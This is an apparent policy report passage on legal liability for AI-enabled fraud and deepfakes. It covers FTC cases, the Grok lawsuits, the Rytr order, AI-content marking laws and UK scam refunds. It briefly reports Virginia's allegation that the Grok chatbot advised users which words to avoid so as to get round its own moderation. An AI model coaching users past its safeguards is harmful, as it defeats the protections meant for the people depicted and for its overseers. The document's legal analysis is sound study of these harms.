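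Yet Meta earns money from the advertisement. In late 2024 it projected that about 10 per cent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. According to one document, the scam advertisements with the greatest legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months. According to another, Meta anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion. Meta told Reuters that the 10 per cent estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" and that the true figure was lower, but did not provide that figure. It also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months.

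The documents also say that Meta banned advertisers only when its software was at least 95 per cent certain that they were committing fraud. A simple calculation shows how cautious that is. Let p be the probability that an advertiser is a fraudster, H the harm a fraudster would do, and B the benefit lost by banning an honest advertiser. Banning is worthwhile for society when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, or:

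p > B / (B + H)

If B is $1,000 and H is $5,000, the threshold is about 17 per cent. A threshold of 95 per cent would be right only if B were 19 times H. A platform has a financial incentive to set the threshold too high if it loses revenue when it bans someone and pays nothing when a fraudster stays.

Meta charged suspected scammers below the threshold more to advertise, and it says that in tests this reduced scam reports and slightly lowered revenue. However, Hua and Spier's model suggests that a higher price may not drive out the most profitable fraudsters. Meta also collects the higher price from those who stay.

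Meta's experience in China suggests that stricter enforcement was possible. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut scams and other banned content from 19 to 9 per cent of Meta's advertising revenue from China. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16 per cent. Meta says that the team was always temporary and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. But an internal document from May 2025 records staff declining to punish the large agencies behind many of the banned advertisements because "the revenue impact is too high".

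## Consumer protection law against deployers and tool makers

The investors in *Bouck* recovered nothing from Meta, and most victims of AI-enabled deception never get as far as they did. A public agency has an easier task because it can challenge a business practice without finding a victim who kept the evidence, and the economic loss rule does not bar its claims. In the United States, the FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and state attorneys general enforce similar state laws. These laws clearly apply to a business that exaggerates its own safeguards or whose chatbot misleads its customers. Whether they also apply to the maker of a tool that others use to deceive is disputed, even within the FTC.

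### What a regulator has to show

*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) sets out the test for deception. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to show that anyone was actually deceived or that the company intended to deceive, so honest mistakes count as deception. A shop whose chatbot wrongly says that a discount ends tonight has probably broken the law, even if nobody at the shop knew the claim was false.

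An unfair practice need not involve a false statement. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

- It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

Suppose the FTC applied this test to a voice-cloning website that does not check whether speakers consent. A loss of $20,000 is substantial. The website would argue that the student's mother could have avoided it by calling her son, and the FTC would reply that scammers create panic to stop victims from making that call. The test's last condition works much like the Hand formula. In the earlier example, omitting the developer's check would be unfair unless the check cost honest customers more than the $400,000 it saved on net.

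Neither test depends on how careful an individual victim was, because the aim is to stop a practice rather than divide a loss between two parties. A false statement does the same damage whether or not the business believed it.

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 similarly prohibits practices that are likely to mislead the average consumer into a decision they would not otherwise make, as well as practices that fall short of professional diligence and distort consumers' choices. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a cable company told a departing customer the wrong end date for his billing period. The EU's highest court held that this could be a misleading practice even though the mistake was honest, only one person was affected, and he could have found the right date himself. The same reasoning seems to cover a chatbot's wrong answer.

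The FTC's main weakness is that it often cannot make a company pay. It usually cannot obtain a fine for a first violation of Section 5, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court ended its usual way of getting refunds for victims. The agency has stronger remedies when a business breaks a specific FTC rule or an earlier order. Many state laws allow fines for a first violation.

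### Businesses whose chatbots mislead customers

The best-known case about a misleading chatbot came from a Canadian small-claims tribunal and did not involve a consumer protection statute. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy an ordinary ticket and apply for the lower fare within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page stating that the airline did not give such refunds after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

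In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The airline had argued, as the tribunal understood it, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also refused to blame Moffatt for not checking the page the chatbot had linked to, because he had no reason to think that one part of the site was more reliable than another.

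Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which lets people recover purely financial losses if they reasonably relied on a careless statement by someone who owed them a duty of care. He therefore had to show that Air Canada had been careless, which a regulator enforcing a consumer protection statute would not normally need to show. The decision does not bind other courts, but it is persuasive. Air Canada knew its own fare rules and could have tested the chatbot against them.

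Some legislatures have ruled out the airline's argument. Under a 2024 Utah law, a business accused of breaking the state's consumer protection laws cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement. A California law that took effect in January 2026 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. It leaves other defences intact, so a voice-cloning website could still argue that the scammer caused the loss. Older laws may be enough for ordinary chatbot cases. Oregon's attorney general, for example, reminded companies that the state's Unlawful Trade Practices Act applies to AI (Regulatory Oversight, *Oregon AG Rosenblum Issues AI Guidance for Businesses*, 2025).

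A Chinese case shows a possible limit to a business's responsibility for its chatbot. A general-purpose assistant gave a user wrong information about a university and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. In a ruling publicised in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court held that the promise did not bind the developer, and it rejected the claim because the developer had taken reasonable care. Air Canada could easily check what its chatbot said about its own fares, but no developer can check every answer a general-purpose assistant gives about every university.

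### Companies that overstate their safeguards

On 23 November 2026 Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue over sexualised images made with Grok, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok* (2026). Baltimore had already sued in March under its own consumer protection ordinance, as the City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026) shows. The states are suing SpaceX, the social network X and SpaceXSI, the company formerly called xAI. Both states allege that the companies deceived the public about how well they prevented such images. Their cases do not rest on the privacy of the people depicted, unlike Jess Asato's claim in London.

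Virginia alleges that the companies misrepresented which safeguards they had and how well they enforced them. For example, X made statements in January about stopping users from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports Virginia's allegation that users could still make sexualised images through Grok's separate app and website. The state also alleges that restricting image generation to paying customers did not stop the abuse but "simply made that generation profitable". Its investigators found that Grok's moderation was inconsistent and that the chatbot would advise users which words to avoid.

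Oregon makes similar claims about misleading assurances and adds two others. According to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026), the state alleges that the companies failed to disclose significant defects they knew about, and that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an "unconscionable" trade practice. The unconscionability claim could succeed even if the companies had never promised anything about safety.

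Both states seek court orders to stop the alleged violations and make the companies give up the resulting gains. They also seek penalties, which for each wilful violation can reach $2,500 in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon. Intent can therefore affect the size of the penalty even when liability does not require it, although Oregon treats a violation as wilful if the company should have known its conduct was illegal.

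The total depends on how the court counts violations. Oregon could collect at most $25,000 for a misleading announcement if the court counted it as a single violation, but up to $250 million if the court counted a violation for each of 10,000 people who saw it. Popular AI reports that Oregon wants the court to count each misrepresentation, omission or unconscionable tactic separately.

X's safety team replied that people who tried to make this material had deliberately broken the terms of service and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". SpaceXSI added that it had promptly tightened its protections and works with the police. These replies are a better defence against the claim that the company caused the images than against the claim that it misled people about its safeguards. If it announced a restriction that did not apply in its own app, the announcement was false whatever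 users intended. It is also hard to say that users who followed the chatbot's own advice were circumventing its safeguards.

However, a company that says it prohibits certain images has not lied merely because some people got past its filters. The courts will have to determine exactly what the companies promised. No court has tested the allegations yet, and Rankin notes that both complaints rely heavily on investigations by journalists.

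A regulator could use the same approach against a voice-cloning website that advertised consent checks it did not run. The regulator could test the claim by uploading a stranger's voice, without tracing any scam to the site. The difficulty would be showing that the false claim was material. Popular AI describes the states' argument that safety assurances affected what people expected when they posted photographs on X. But the student's mother had never heard of the cloning website, and its customers may not care whether it protects strangers like her.

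Assurances about children's safety are more obviously material to parents. On 17 November 2026, Oregon announced a $2.035 billion legal action against OpenAI. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026) accuses the company of endangering children and lying to parents.

The FTC is also investigating AI companies. By December 2025, it was examining several companies' advertising, safety and data handling under a power that lets it demand information for a study without suspecting a particular violation, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*. In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law. It wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according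 to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. These requests would help the FTC compare the companies' promises with their conduct, but a subpoena is not a finding that anyone broke the law. The FTC does not appear to have announced any findings by early December 2026.

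### Liability for supplying the means to deceive

It is harder to hold a company liable when it tells no lies itself but sells a tool to someone who does. The FTC's main theory for such cases is "means and instrumentalities" liability, under which a business that gives others the means to mislead the public breaks Section 5 itself. Ferguson traces it to *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922), in which a manufacturer had sold shops clothing falsely labeled as wool. The manufacturer argued that it had not deceived the shopkeepers, because they knew the truth. The Supreme Court still held it responsible, because it had supplied the means of defrauding the shops' customers.

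The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, which ended the Rytr case, recognises at least three situations in which this theory may apply:

- A supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, such as a misleading price list, which they pass on to consumers.
- The product is inherently deceptive. The FTC used this argument for decades against makers of punch boards, which shops used to run illegal lotteries.
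- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break Section 5. In *Waltham Watch Co. v. FTC* (1963), a clockmaker had licensed its famous trademark to a company that it knew was using the name to mislead buyers about who made its clocks.

A voice-cloning tool has honest uses, so under this theory the website's liability would usually depend on what it knew or should have known about the man who cloned the student's voice.

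### The Rytr case

The FTC tried to apply the theory to generative AI in a case against Rytr, a small company that sold a writing assistant. The tool had 43 settings for different kinds of text, such as emails, blogs and product descriptions. From April 2021, one setting produced customer reviews. A user entered keywords or a product's name, chose a tone and received up to three drafts. A $29 monthly subscription allowed unlimited text.

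On 25 September 2024 the FTC published a complaint against Rytr, with Ferguson and fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak dissenting. The majority alleged that the tool's reviews included specific details unrelated to anything the user had typed, so they would almost certainly be false if users posted them unchanged. It also cited the volume of reviews. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2024) summarises the complaint as alleging that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000. The majority concluded that the feature had little or no legitimate use, and accused Rytr of both supplying the means of deception and engaging in an unfair practice.

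Rytr settled, accepting an order that banned it from offering any service dedicated to generating reviews or testimonials (Federal Register, 2024). The order became final on 16 December 2024 and was due to last 20 years.

Ferguson objected that a customer could use the tool to draft an honest review. He argued that under the majority's theory, makers of pencils, printers and word processors would also be breaking the law, because someone might use their products to lie. He added that restricting a tool that helps people write raises free-speech concerns. Both dissenters stressed that the complaint did not identify any review generated by Rytr that anyone had posted.

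Holyoak also thought the majority had ignored the tool's benefits. She argued that even an inaccurate draft could be useful. For example, a draft review of a dog shampoo might mention shedding and remind the owner that the dog had been shedding more since using it. In her view, the ban would have been too broad even if the FTC had shown a violation.

The dissenters' view prevailed after the change of government. Ferguson became chairman in January 2025, and in July the White House's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review past orders that might unduly burden AI innovation. On 22 December 2025 both remaining commissioners voted to set the Rytr order aside, with the company's consent. They found that the complaint fitted none of the recognised situations and showed no likely injury to consumers. The law blog Inside Privacy describes this as the FTC's first action under the plan, and Hogan Lovells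 notes that the agency very rarely cancels such an order on its own initiative. The FTC still acted against fake reviews, and on the same day it sent warning letters to ten companies that might have broken its rule on them.

The dissenters were right about the missing evidence. If subscribers were posting thousands of reviews, investigators should have been able to find one. But the comparison with pencils is weak, because a pencil does not invent the details of a customer's experience. The commissioners wrote in 2025 that nobody had alleged that Rytr itself created deceptive marketing material, yet the FTC's 2024 summary describes an allegation that the service "created false and deceptive written content". Someone who generates 10,000 reviews is unlikely to have tried 10,000 products. Limiting reviews per account, or requiring users to supply the facts, would have dealt with the worst abuse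 and still let honest customers use the tool to draft reviews.

No judge ruled on any of this. Holyoak warned in 2024 that settlements let the FTC advance theories that a court might reject. If the agency later cancels its own settlement, the theory still hasn't been tested in court.

### What a supplier must know

Ferguson accepts that even a tool with honest uses can be a means of deception if the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to deceive. His best argument for this condition is that other areas of law draw a similar line. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), the Supreme Court refused to hold the maker of video recorders liable for customers' illegal copying, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), it held that file-sharing companies could be liable because they had distributed their software to promote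 infringement.

The best argument against requiring knowledge for liability is that it gives suppliers a reason not to find out. Holyoak noted that the complaint did not allege that Rytr tracked what users did with their drafts. If not tracking use helps a company's defence, a voice-cloning company has a reason to delete its customers' scripts without reading them. The words "reason to know" reduce this problem if courts count obvious warning signs, such as repeated complaints about an account or a script in which a stranger's voice begs for money. But the commissioners who set aside the Rytr order did not think thousands of reviews from one account were enough.

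The FTC had already faced this question when it wrote its 2024 rule against impersonating a business or a government body. An earlier draft also covered anyone who supplied the means of impersonation. The FTC removed that provision after commenters objected, as Ferguson describes, that it would impose strict liability on unwitting suppliers. In March 2024 the agency proposed to cover only suppliers who knew or had reason to know that customers would use their goods or services for impersonation. It also proposed to ban the impersonation of individuals.

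The FTC had not adopted either proposal when Ferguson became chairman, and it does not appear to have adopted either since. The rule therefore applies to a caller who pretends to be from a bank, but not to the man who used the student's voice to pose as her son. It does not cover the website in either case, although Section 5 still might.

A supplier with weak safeguards may be liable for an unfair practice even without proof of what it knew about each customer. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that the company behind the website Qchex had itself committed an unfair practice. Qchex created and sent cheques for anyone who typed in bank account details. It did too little to check that customers had the right to use the accounts, and fraudsters used it to draw cheques on strangers' accounts. A website that clones any voice a customer uploads is in a similar position. The FTC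 had much better evidence against Qchex than against Rytr, though, because accounts that Qchex later froze for fraud had produced more than 150,000 cheques.

### How penalties can reward silence

A company can comply with a law that punishes only false safety claims by making the claims true or by no longer making them. Suppose a voice-cloning website could run a consent check for $200,000 a year. Advertising the check would bring in only $50,000 of extra business, because the check protects strangers rather than customers. The expected penalty for falsely claiming to run it is $300,000. The table shows how the website's choices affect its profit, with and without a second expected penalty of $250,000 for the unfair practice of operating without the check. All the figures are invented.

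| What the website does | Penalty for false claims only | Penalties for false claims and unfairness |
|---|---:|---:|
| Omits the check and says nothing | $0 | −$250,000 |
| Omits the check but claims to run it | −$250,000 | −$500,000 |
| Runs the check and advertises it | −$150,000 | −$150,000 |

If the law punishes only false claims, the website does best by omitting the check and not mentioning it. A larger penalty for false claims would not change this. Running the check is the best choice only if customers will pay more for it than it costs, or if the law also penalises omitting it. Deception law is therefore more useful when customers value the safeguard, as parents do when they choose a chatbot for a child.

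A company can also deceive consumers by omitting a material fact, so saying nothing does not always protect it from liability. Oregon is trying to reach such companies with its claim about undisclosed defects. But disclosure to customers would do little for the targets of a voice scam, and a notice that a website does not verify consent would show scammers that they can use it.

Unfairness law gives a more direct incentive, but companies deciding whether to pay for safeguards may doubt that anyone will enforce it. The Rytr order was meant to last 20 years but lasted just over one because control of the FTC changed. State attorneys general make enforcement less dependent on one election, and Hogan Lovells expected them to become more active after the FTC's reversal.

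## Statutory duties to mark and disclose AI-generated content

The European Union, China, India and California require AI tools by law to mark what they produce. Most of these laws also require users or platforms to tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. A regulator enforcing these duties has to prove only that the mark or label was missing, whereas under unfairness law it has to argue in each case that the company should have had a particular safeguard.

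### Marking and disclosure under the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act assigns marking and disclosure to different parties. The "provider" of a generative system must mark the system's output in a form that software can read. The "deployer", meaning whoever uses the system for professional purposes, must tell people when the result is a deepfake.

In the voice scam, the man who makes the call is the deployer. The voice-cloning website counts as a provider, even though it rents its speech model, because it offers the service under its own name. The company that trained the model has no marking duty because Article 50 covers systems, not models. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) only encourage such companies to build marking into their models.

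A provider must also give people a way to detect its marks. Marking and detection together must be effective, reliable, robust (including against deliberate attacks) and compatible with other companies' systems, as far as technically feasible. The mark shows that content is artificial but not who made it, and the European Commission advises providers not to process information about the creator for this purpose. Marking therefore falls short of the traceability that Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues want from a safe tool.

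Providers do not have to mark standard edits, such as grammar correction or noise reduction, or changes that largely preserve the input's meaning. They must mark realistic copies of a particular person's voice. The guidelines exempt assistive technology that turns a disabled person's own words into speech, so the rule should not burden someone who has lost their voice through illness.

The deployer's disclosure must be visible or audible without special software, so an invisible watermark is not enough. A deepfake can be an image, a video or a sound recording, even if the deployer did not intend to deceive anyone. An advertisement counts as a deepfake if AI makes the product look better than it is. Obviously satirical or artistic works need only a discreet notice. Deployers must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial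 responsibility.

People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duty to disclose, even if they post deepfakes on social media. But the guidelines treat any activity that regularly earns money as professional, so scammers who make a living by calling people in the EU with AI-generated voices are legally required to tell them that the voices are fake.

Article 50 also requires providers to design chatbots and AI agents so that people know they are dealing with a machine. According to the guidelines, an agent should also disclose whom it is acting for. That could help the couriers in Krook's scenario, whom an agent hires to collect money from victims. But the duty covers only direct contact with the AI system. If a scammer copies a chatbot's messages into a dating app, this rule does not require the chatbot's provider to inform the recipient.

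### Dates, the code of practice and fines

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December to comply with the marking duty. That duty now covers both old and new systems. The law firm COBALT explains that content already in circulation before August does not need a mark.

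Independent experts drew up a code of practice on how to comply, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026 (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). The code is voluntary. It generally calls for providers to combine several layers of marking, and the Commission has assessed it as adequate, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Following the code helps a company demonstrate compliance but does not create a legal presumption of compliance. In August, Anthropic set out how it would mark text written by its model Claude (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

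The maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. A voice-cloning start-up with a turnover of €2 million would therefore risk a fine of at most €60,000, which could be less than the cost of a good marking system. Authorities can also order a company to correct or withdraw a system, and a start-up with only one product may fear that more than the fine.

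### The ban on systems that make intimate images

Labelling a sexual deepfake does little for the person shown in it, so the July amendments also ban some AI systems. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not offer in the EU an AI system intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban also covers sexual images of children.

The ban can also cover a general image generator if users can predictably produce such images without significant technical changes and the company lacks reasonable safeguards against foreseeable misuse. The European Union gives refusal training, filters and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. A company must also respond when people report misuse. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover, according to AlgeriaTech.

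The ban also covers deployers who use a system to make such images. It does not seem to cover a teenager who makes such images of a classmate, because the act exempts purely personal use, though national criminal law may still apply.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the AI Act pays relatively little attention to malicious misuse. The new ban is an exception, and its test would suit voice cloning well, since fraud is a foreseeable misuse and a consent check is a reasonable safeguard. The act prohibits AI systems that use deceptive techniques to cause significant harm, but it does not specify what safeguards a general voice-cloning tool must have.

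### China, India and California

The EU's guidelines encourage social networks to preserve marks, but a network that only carries other people's content is not a deployer and has no duty under Article 50. The Digital Services Act may still require the largest networks to label deepfakes to reduce risks. The other three laws give platforms more definite duties.

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. The service that generates the content must put a hidden label in the file's metadata, the information stored alongside the image or sound. It must also add a visible or audible label to content that could confuse the public, including cloned voices. A person who uploads AI-generated content has to declare it. The platform then checks the file and chooses one of three labels:

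- If the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform labels it as such.
- If the metadata has no such label but the uploader declares the content, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated.
- If neither applies but the platform finds other traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected to be AI-generated.

The platform can therefore catch some content that the generating service failed to mark and the uploader failed to declare. A user may request a file without the visible label, but the service must first make the user responsible for labelling it, and must keep records for at least six months. Those records could help police find a deceiver, which an EU mark alone would not do.

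India's rules, in force since 20 February 2026, require services that offer AI tools to label the output prominently and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata that identifies the tool. Audio must begin with a spoken disclosure. Large social networks must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, use technical measures to verify the answer, and display a label. The rules also require toolmakers to take reasonable technical measures against certain unlawful content, including content that misrepresents a real person's voice in a way likely to deceive. This last requirement is closer to a duty to prevent the voice scam than anything in Article 50.

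California's AI Transparency Act applies to generative systems with more than a million monthly users, so a small voice-cloning website could fall outside it. It covers images, video and audio but not text. Companies must embed a hidden disclosure that names the company and the system, offer users a visible label, and provide a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment moved the start date to 2 August 2026. From January 2027, it also requires large platforms to show users any origin data they find in files and bars them from knowingly removing it.

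| Law | Who marks | Who detects | Who discloses | Who pays for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider of the AI system | Anyone, with means the provider supplies | Professional user | Provider or professional user, through fines |
| China | Generating service | Platform | Uploader and platform | Whichever party fails, under existing laws |
| India | Service offering the tool | Large social network | Uploader and large social network | The service or network, which can lose its safe harbour |
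| California | Provider with over a million monthly users | Anyone, with the provider's free tool; large platforms from 2027 | Large platforms from 2027 | Provider or platform, through civil penalties |

A *safe harbour* protects a party from liability if the party meets stated conditions. An Indian network that loses this protection can be sued or prosecuted over what its users post. In California, the penalty is $5,000 per violation per day, so a violation lasting a year could cost about $1.8 million.

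### How a mark reaches the viewer

An AI tool that generates a video can record the video's origin in the metadata and sign that record cryptographically, so that software can detect changes to the record. The C2PA standard, which Adobe, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI support, works this way. The tool can also put a watermark in the picture or sound itself. Google's watermark, SynthID, is designed to survive compression and editing. *Deepfakes-as-a-Service Meets State Laws* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Google has applied it to more than 10 billion pieces of content.

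When the user uploads the video, the social network usually compresses it and may discard the metadata. A watermark is more likely to survive, but the network needs the right detector to find it. The network must then decide to display a label where viewers will notice it.

The losses at each stage compound. If 80 per cent of fakes came from tools that mark their output, 70 per cent of those marks survived the upload, and networks displayed a label for 60 per cent of the marks that remained, viewers would see labels on only about 34 per cent of fakes.

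Measured rates of marking and labelling were also low before the EU duty began. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated Content and Implications under the EU AI Act* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate watermarking in 38 per cent and deepfake labelling in 18 per cent. In October 2025 the publication Indicator reported that large platforms had correctly labelled only about 30 per cent of 516 AI-generated test posts. The same month, The Washington Post uploaded a marked AI video to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it was not real. Compliance may have improved since the laws took effect, but these figures suggest that much of the problem lay with platforms that did not pass on the information.

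### Marks on a telephone call

If the student's mother lived in the EU, the website would have to mark the cloned voice. A mark in the file's metadata would not reach her, because a telephone call carries only the sound. A watermark in the sound might survive the call's compression, but Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), in *How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?*, found that none of the nine audio watermarks they tested withstood every kind of distortion they tried.

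Even if the watermark survived, Article 50 does not require the telephone company or the maker of the mother's phone to look for it. The act requires the provider to inform people no later than their first exposure to the content. For machine-readable marks, the European Commission interprets this as the moment when a person opens the detection tool to check, so the mother would have to suspect the call before the mark could help her.

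A phone that checked every call automatically would be much more useful. Suppose one call in 1,000 uses a fake voice, half of the fakes carry a readable watermark, and the detector wrongly flags one genuine call in 100,000. Out of 100,000 calls, it would flag 50 of the 100 fakes and about one genuine call, so about 98 per cent of its alarms would be correct, compared with 0.35 per cent for the human listener in the earlier example. An alarm would show only that the voice was synthetic, so an honest company's automated assistant would also set it off, but that is enough to warn a mother who believes she is talking to her son.

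The detector would still miss every fake from a tool that adds no watermark. Article 50 applies to complete AI systems even when they are free and open-source, but not to an open-source model published as a component. If a scammer ran such a model privately to produce a voice, only the scammer would have a duty to mark it.

### Which deceptions the duties can reach

Marking and disclosure duties work best on businesses that want to obey the law, such as an advertiser that uses an AI-generated influencer or a shop with a chatbot that customers might mistake for a person. These businesses take the threat of a fine seriously, and disclosure costs them little.

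Among frauds, public investment advertisements are the most promising target for marking rules. A scammer who makes a celebrity video with a mainstream tool will not disclose that it is AI-generated, but he may leave the tool's mark in place, and the social network can check for that mark before accepting his money. The network could also require extra proof of identity for advertisements with marked images of famous people. That would not depend on viewers noticing a label or changing their beliefs because of it. Because investment scams cause most of the reported AI-related losses, even a partial check could matter more for these advertisements than for telephone calls.

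These duties are harder to apply to private messages, because platforms may be unable to inspect them and a false promise in plain text may carry no detectable mark. The duties do not cover a genuine photograph with a false caption.

### Why a breach rarely compensates the target

If the website failed to mark the cloned voice, a regulator could fine it, but the mother would not receive the money. Fines that the EU's AI Office imposes go into the EU budget, and California's penalties go to public authorities. India's approach helps victims more because a network that loses its safe harbour is easier to sue, though a victim still needs a valid claim against it.

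A breach could also support an ordinary lawsuit. The National Law Review predicts that industry standards for marking will influence what courts regard as reasonable care. In Germany, the mother could argue that Article 50 is a protective statute that allows claims for financial loss, since one of its purposes is to reduce fraud. It is unsettled whether courts will accept this argument. She would also have to prove that a mark would have prevented her loss, which would be difficult if nothing on her phone could have detected the mark.

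## Rules that move scam losses from customers to banks, telecoms firms and platforms

Unlike a fine for a missing watermark, a bank refund repays the person who lost money. Britain now makes payment firms refund most victims of domestic transfer scams. Singapore, Australia and the European Union have chosen narrower rules that also involve telecoms firms or online platforms. Only the British rule has produced enough data to show the effects of shifting losses away from victims.

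### Payments the customer authorised

When a thief takes money from an account without the customer's permission, the bank normally has to refund it, even if the customer was careless. In one case, a Polish woman typed her login details into a fake copy of her bank's website, and the thief took about €700. The bank accused her of gross negligence and refused to pay. In October 2026 the EU's highest court held that the bank must refund her first. The bank may then try to recover the money, but it has to prove the gross negligence (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Payment services*, 2026).

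The student's mother has no such protection, because she ordered the $20,000 transfer herself. The industry calls this an *authorised push payment*. Banks could traditionally answer that they had done what the customer asked.

### Britain's reimbursement rule

Many large British banks at first refunded these victims under a voluntary code. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, reports that banks under the code returned 68 per cent of their customers' losses in 2023. Other firms returned 17 per cent, excluding one bank that had its own refund guarantee.

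Since October 2024, Britain has required banks to refund individuals, very small businesses and small charities who send money to a scammer's British account through Faster Payments, the country's instant transfer system, or CHAPS, which handles large same-day payments. The customer's bank normally has five business days to pay. It may deduct up to £100 and need not refund more than £85,000 per claim. It then collects half of the refund from the firm that received the money. Before the rule, receiving firms had generally paid nothing when a scammer used one of their accounts.

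The rule excludes payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a customer's own accounts. It also excludes larger businesses. National Law Review's *Corporate Fraud and Institutional Liability in the Age of Deepfakes* (2026) describes an employee in Hong Kong who joined a video call with deepfaked colleagues and then made 15 transfers totalling nearly $25 million. A British company as large as that employee's would have no claim under the rule.

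Customers must take account of relevant warnings, report the scam promptly, answer the bank's questions and agree to a police report. The bank can refuse a refund only if it proves that the customer failed to do one of these things through gross negligence, which is much worse than ordinary carelessness. It cannot refuse on this ground if the customer's vulnerability made it materially harder for them to protect themselves. The mother's failure to ring her son would therefore count against her only if her bank had warned her to ring him and could show that ignoring the warning was grossly negligent.

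### What changed after October 2024

Frontier Economics compared scams from April to December 2023 with those in the rule's first year, allowing for a summer peak. The value of scams over Faster Payments was about 21 per cent lower under the rule, a fall of £73 million a year. The last two rows of the table compare 2023 with 2025 and cover payments outside the rule.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
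| Scam losses per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Share of losses refunded | 54% | 65% |
| Yearly losses on scam payments abroad | £21 million | £60 million |
| Yearly losses on scam payments to crypto exchanges | £59 million | £153 million |

According to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026), victims whose claims firms accepted as reimbursable had received £316 million, or 88 per cent of their losses, by March 2026. Firms accepted about 301,500 of 438,300 claims. The lower figure of 65 per cent from Frontier Economics also counts many losses that the rule excludes, so it is a better guide to what victims as a whole get back. Refund rates at individual firms ranged from 21 to 94 per cent, although differences in record-keeping explain some of that gap.

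Payment firms also improved their monitoring, wrote more specific warnings and hired specialists to talk customers out of suspicious payments. They looked harder for "mule" accounts, which criminals use to receive and move stolen money. One firm outside the voluntary code said the new liability had prompted a review led by its chief executive. The firm introduced machine-learning models and a system for holding risky payments, and its losses were about half what it had forecast.

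The rule made firms pay for scam losses and let them choose how to prevent scams, without requiring any of these measures. Shavell's theory predicts this advantage for strict liability.

The new controls delayed some legitimate payments, especially those going abroad or to crypto exchanges. Frontier Economics found limited evidence of serious inconvenience, and the number of Faster Payments kept rising each year.

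### How much of the fall the rule caused

The rule applied to every firm at once, so there is no comparison group. Losses were also falling before it took effect. Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP scam performance data released by PSR* reports that they were 18 per cent lower in the first half of 2024 than a year earlier. Firms had known the final rules since December 2023, and their preparations may explain the early fall, but something else could have caused it.

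Better evidence comes from comparing firms. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by between 52 and 94 per cent, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23 per cent. This is what one would expect if liability caused the fall, because the first group faced the largest liability for their size. However, firms with unusually bad figures in one period tend to improve in the next, and some of these firms had weak controls that they might have had to fix even without the rule. The rule probably caused a substantial part of the fall, but its exact share is unknown.

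That uncertainty matters because the estimated benefit is not much larger than the cost. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention, claims handling and compliance. If the rule caused the whole £73 million fall, it saved a net £17 million to £29 million a year. If it caused only half, it cost more than it saved. This calculation excludes the increase in refunds, which Frontier Economics values at £39 million a year to victims, because refunds shift losses without reducing them.

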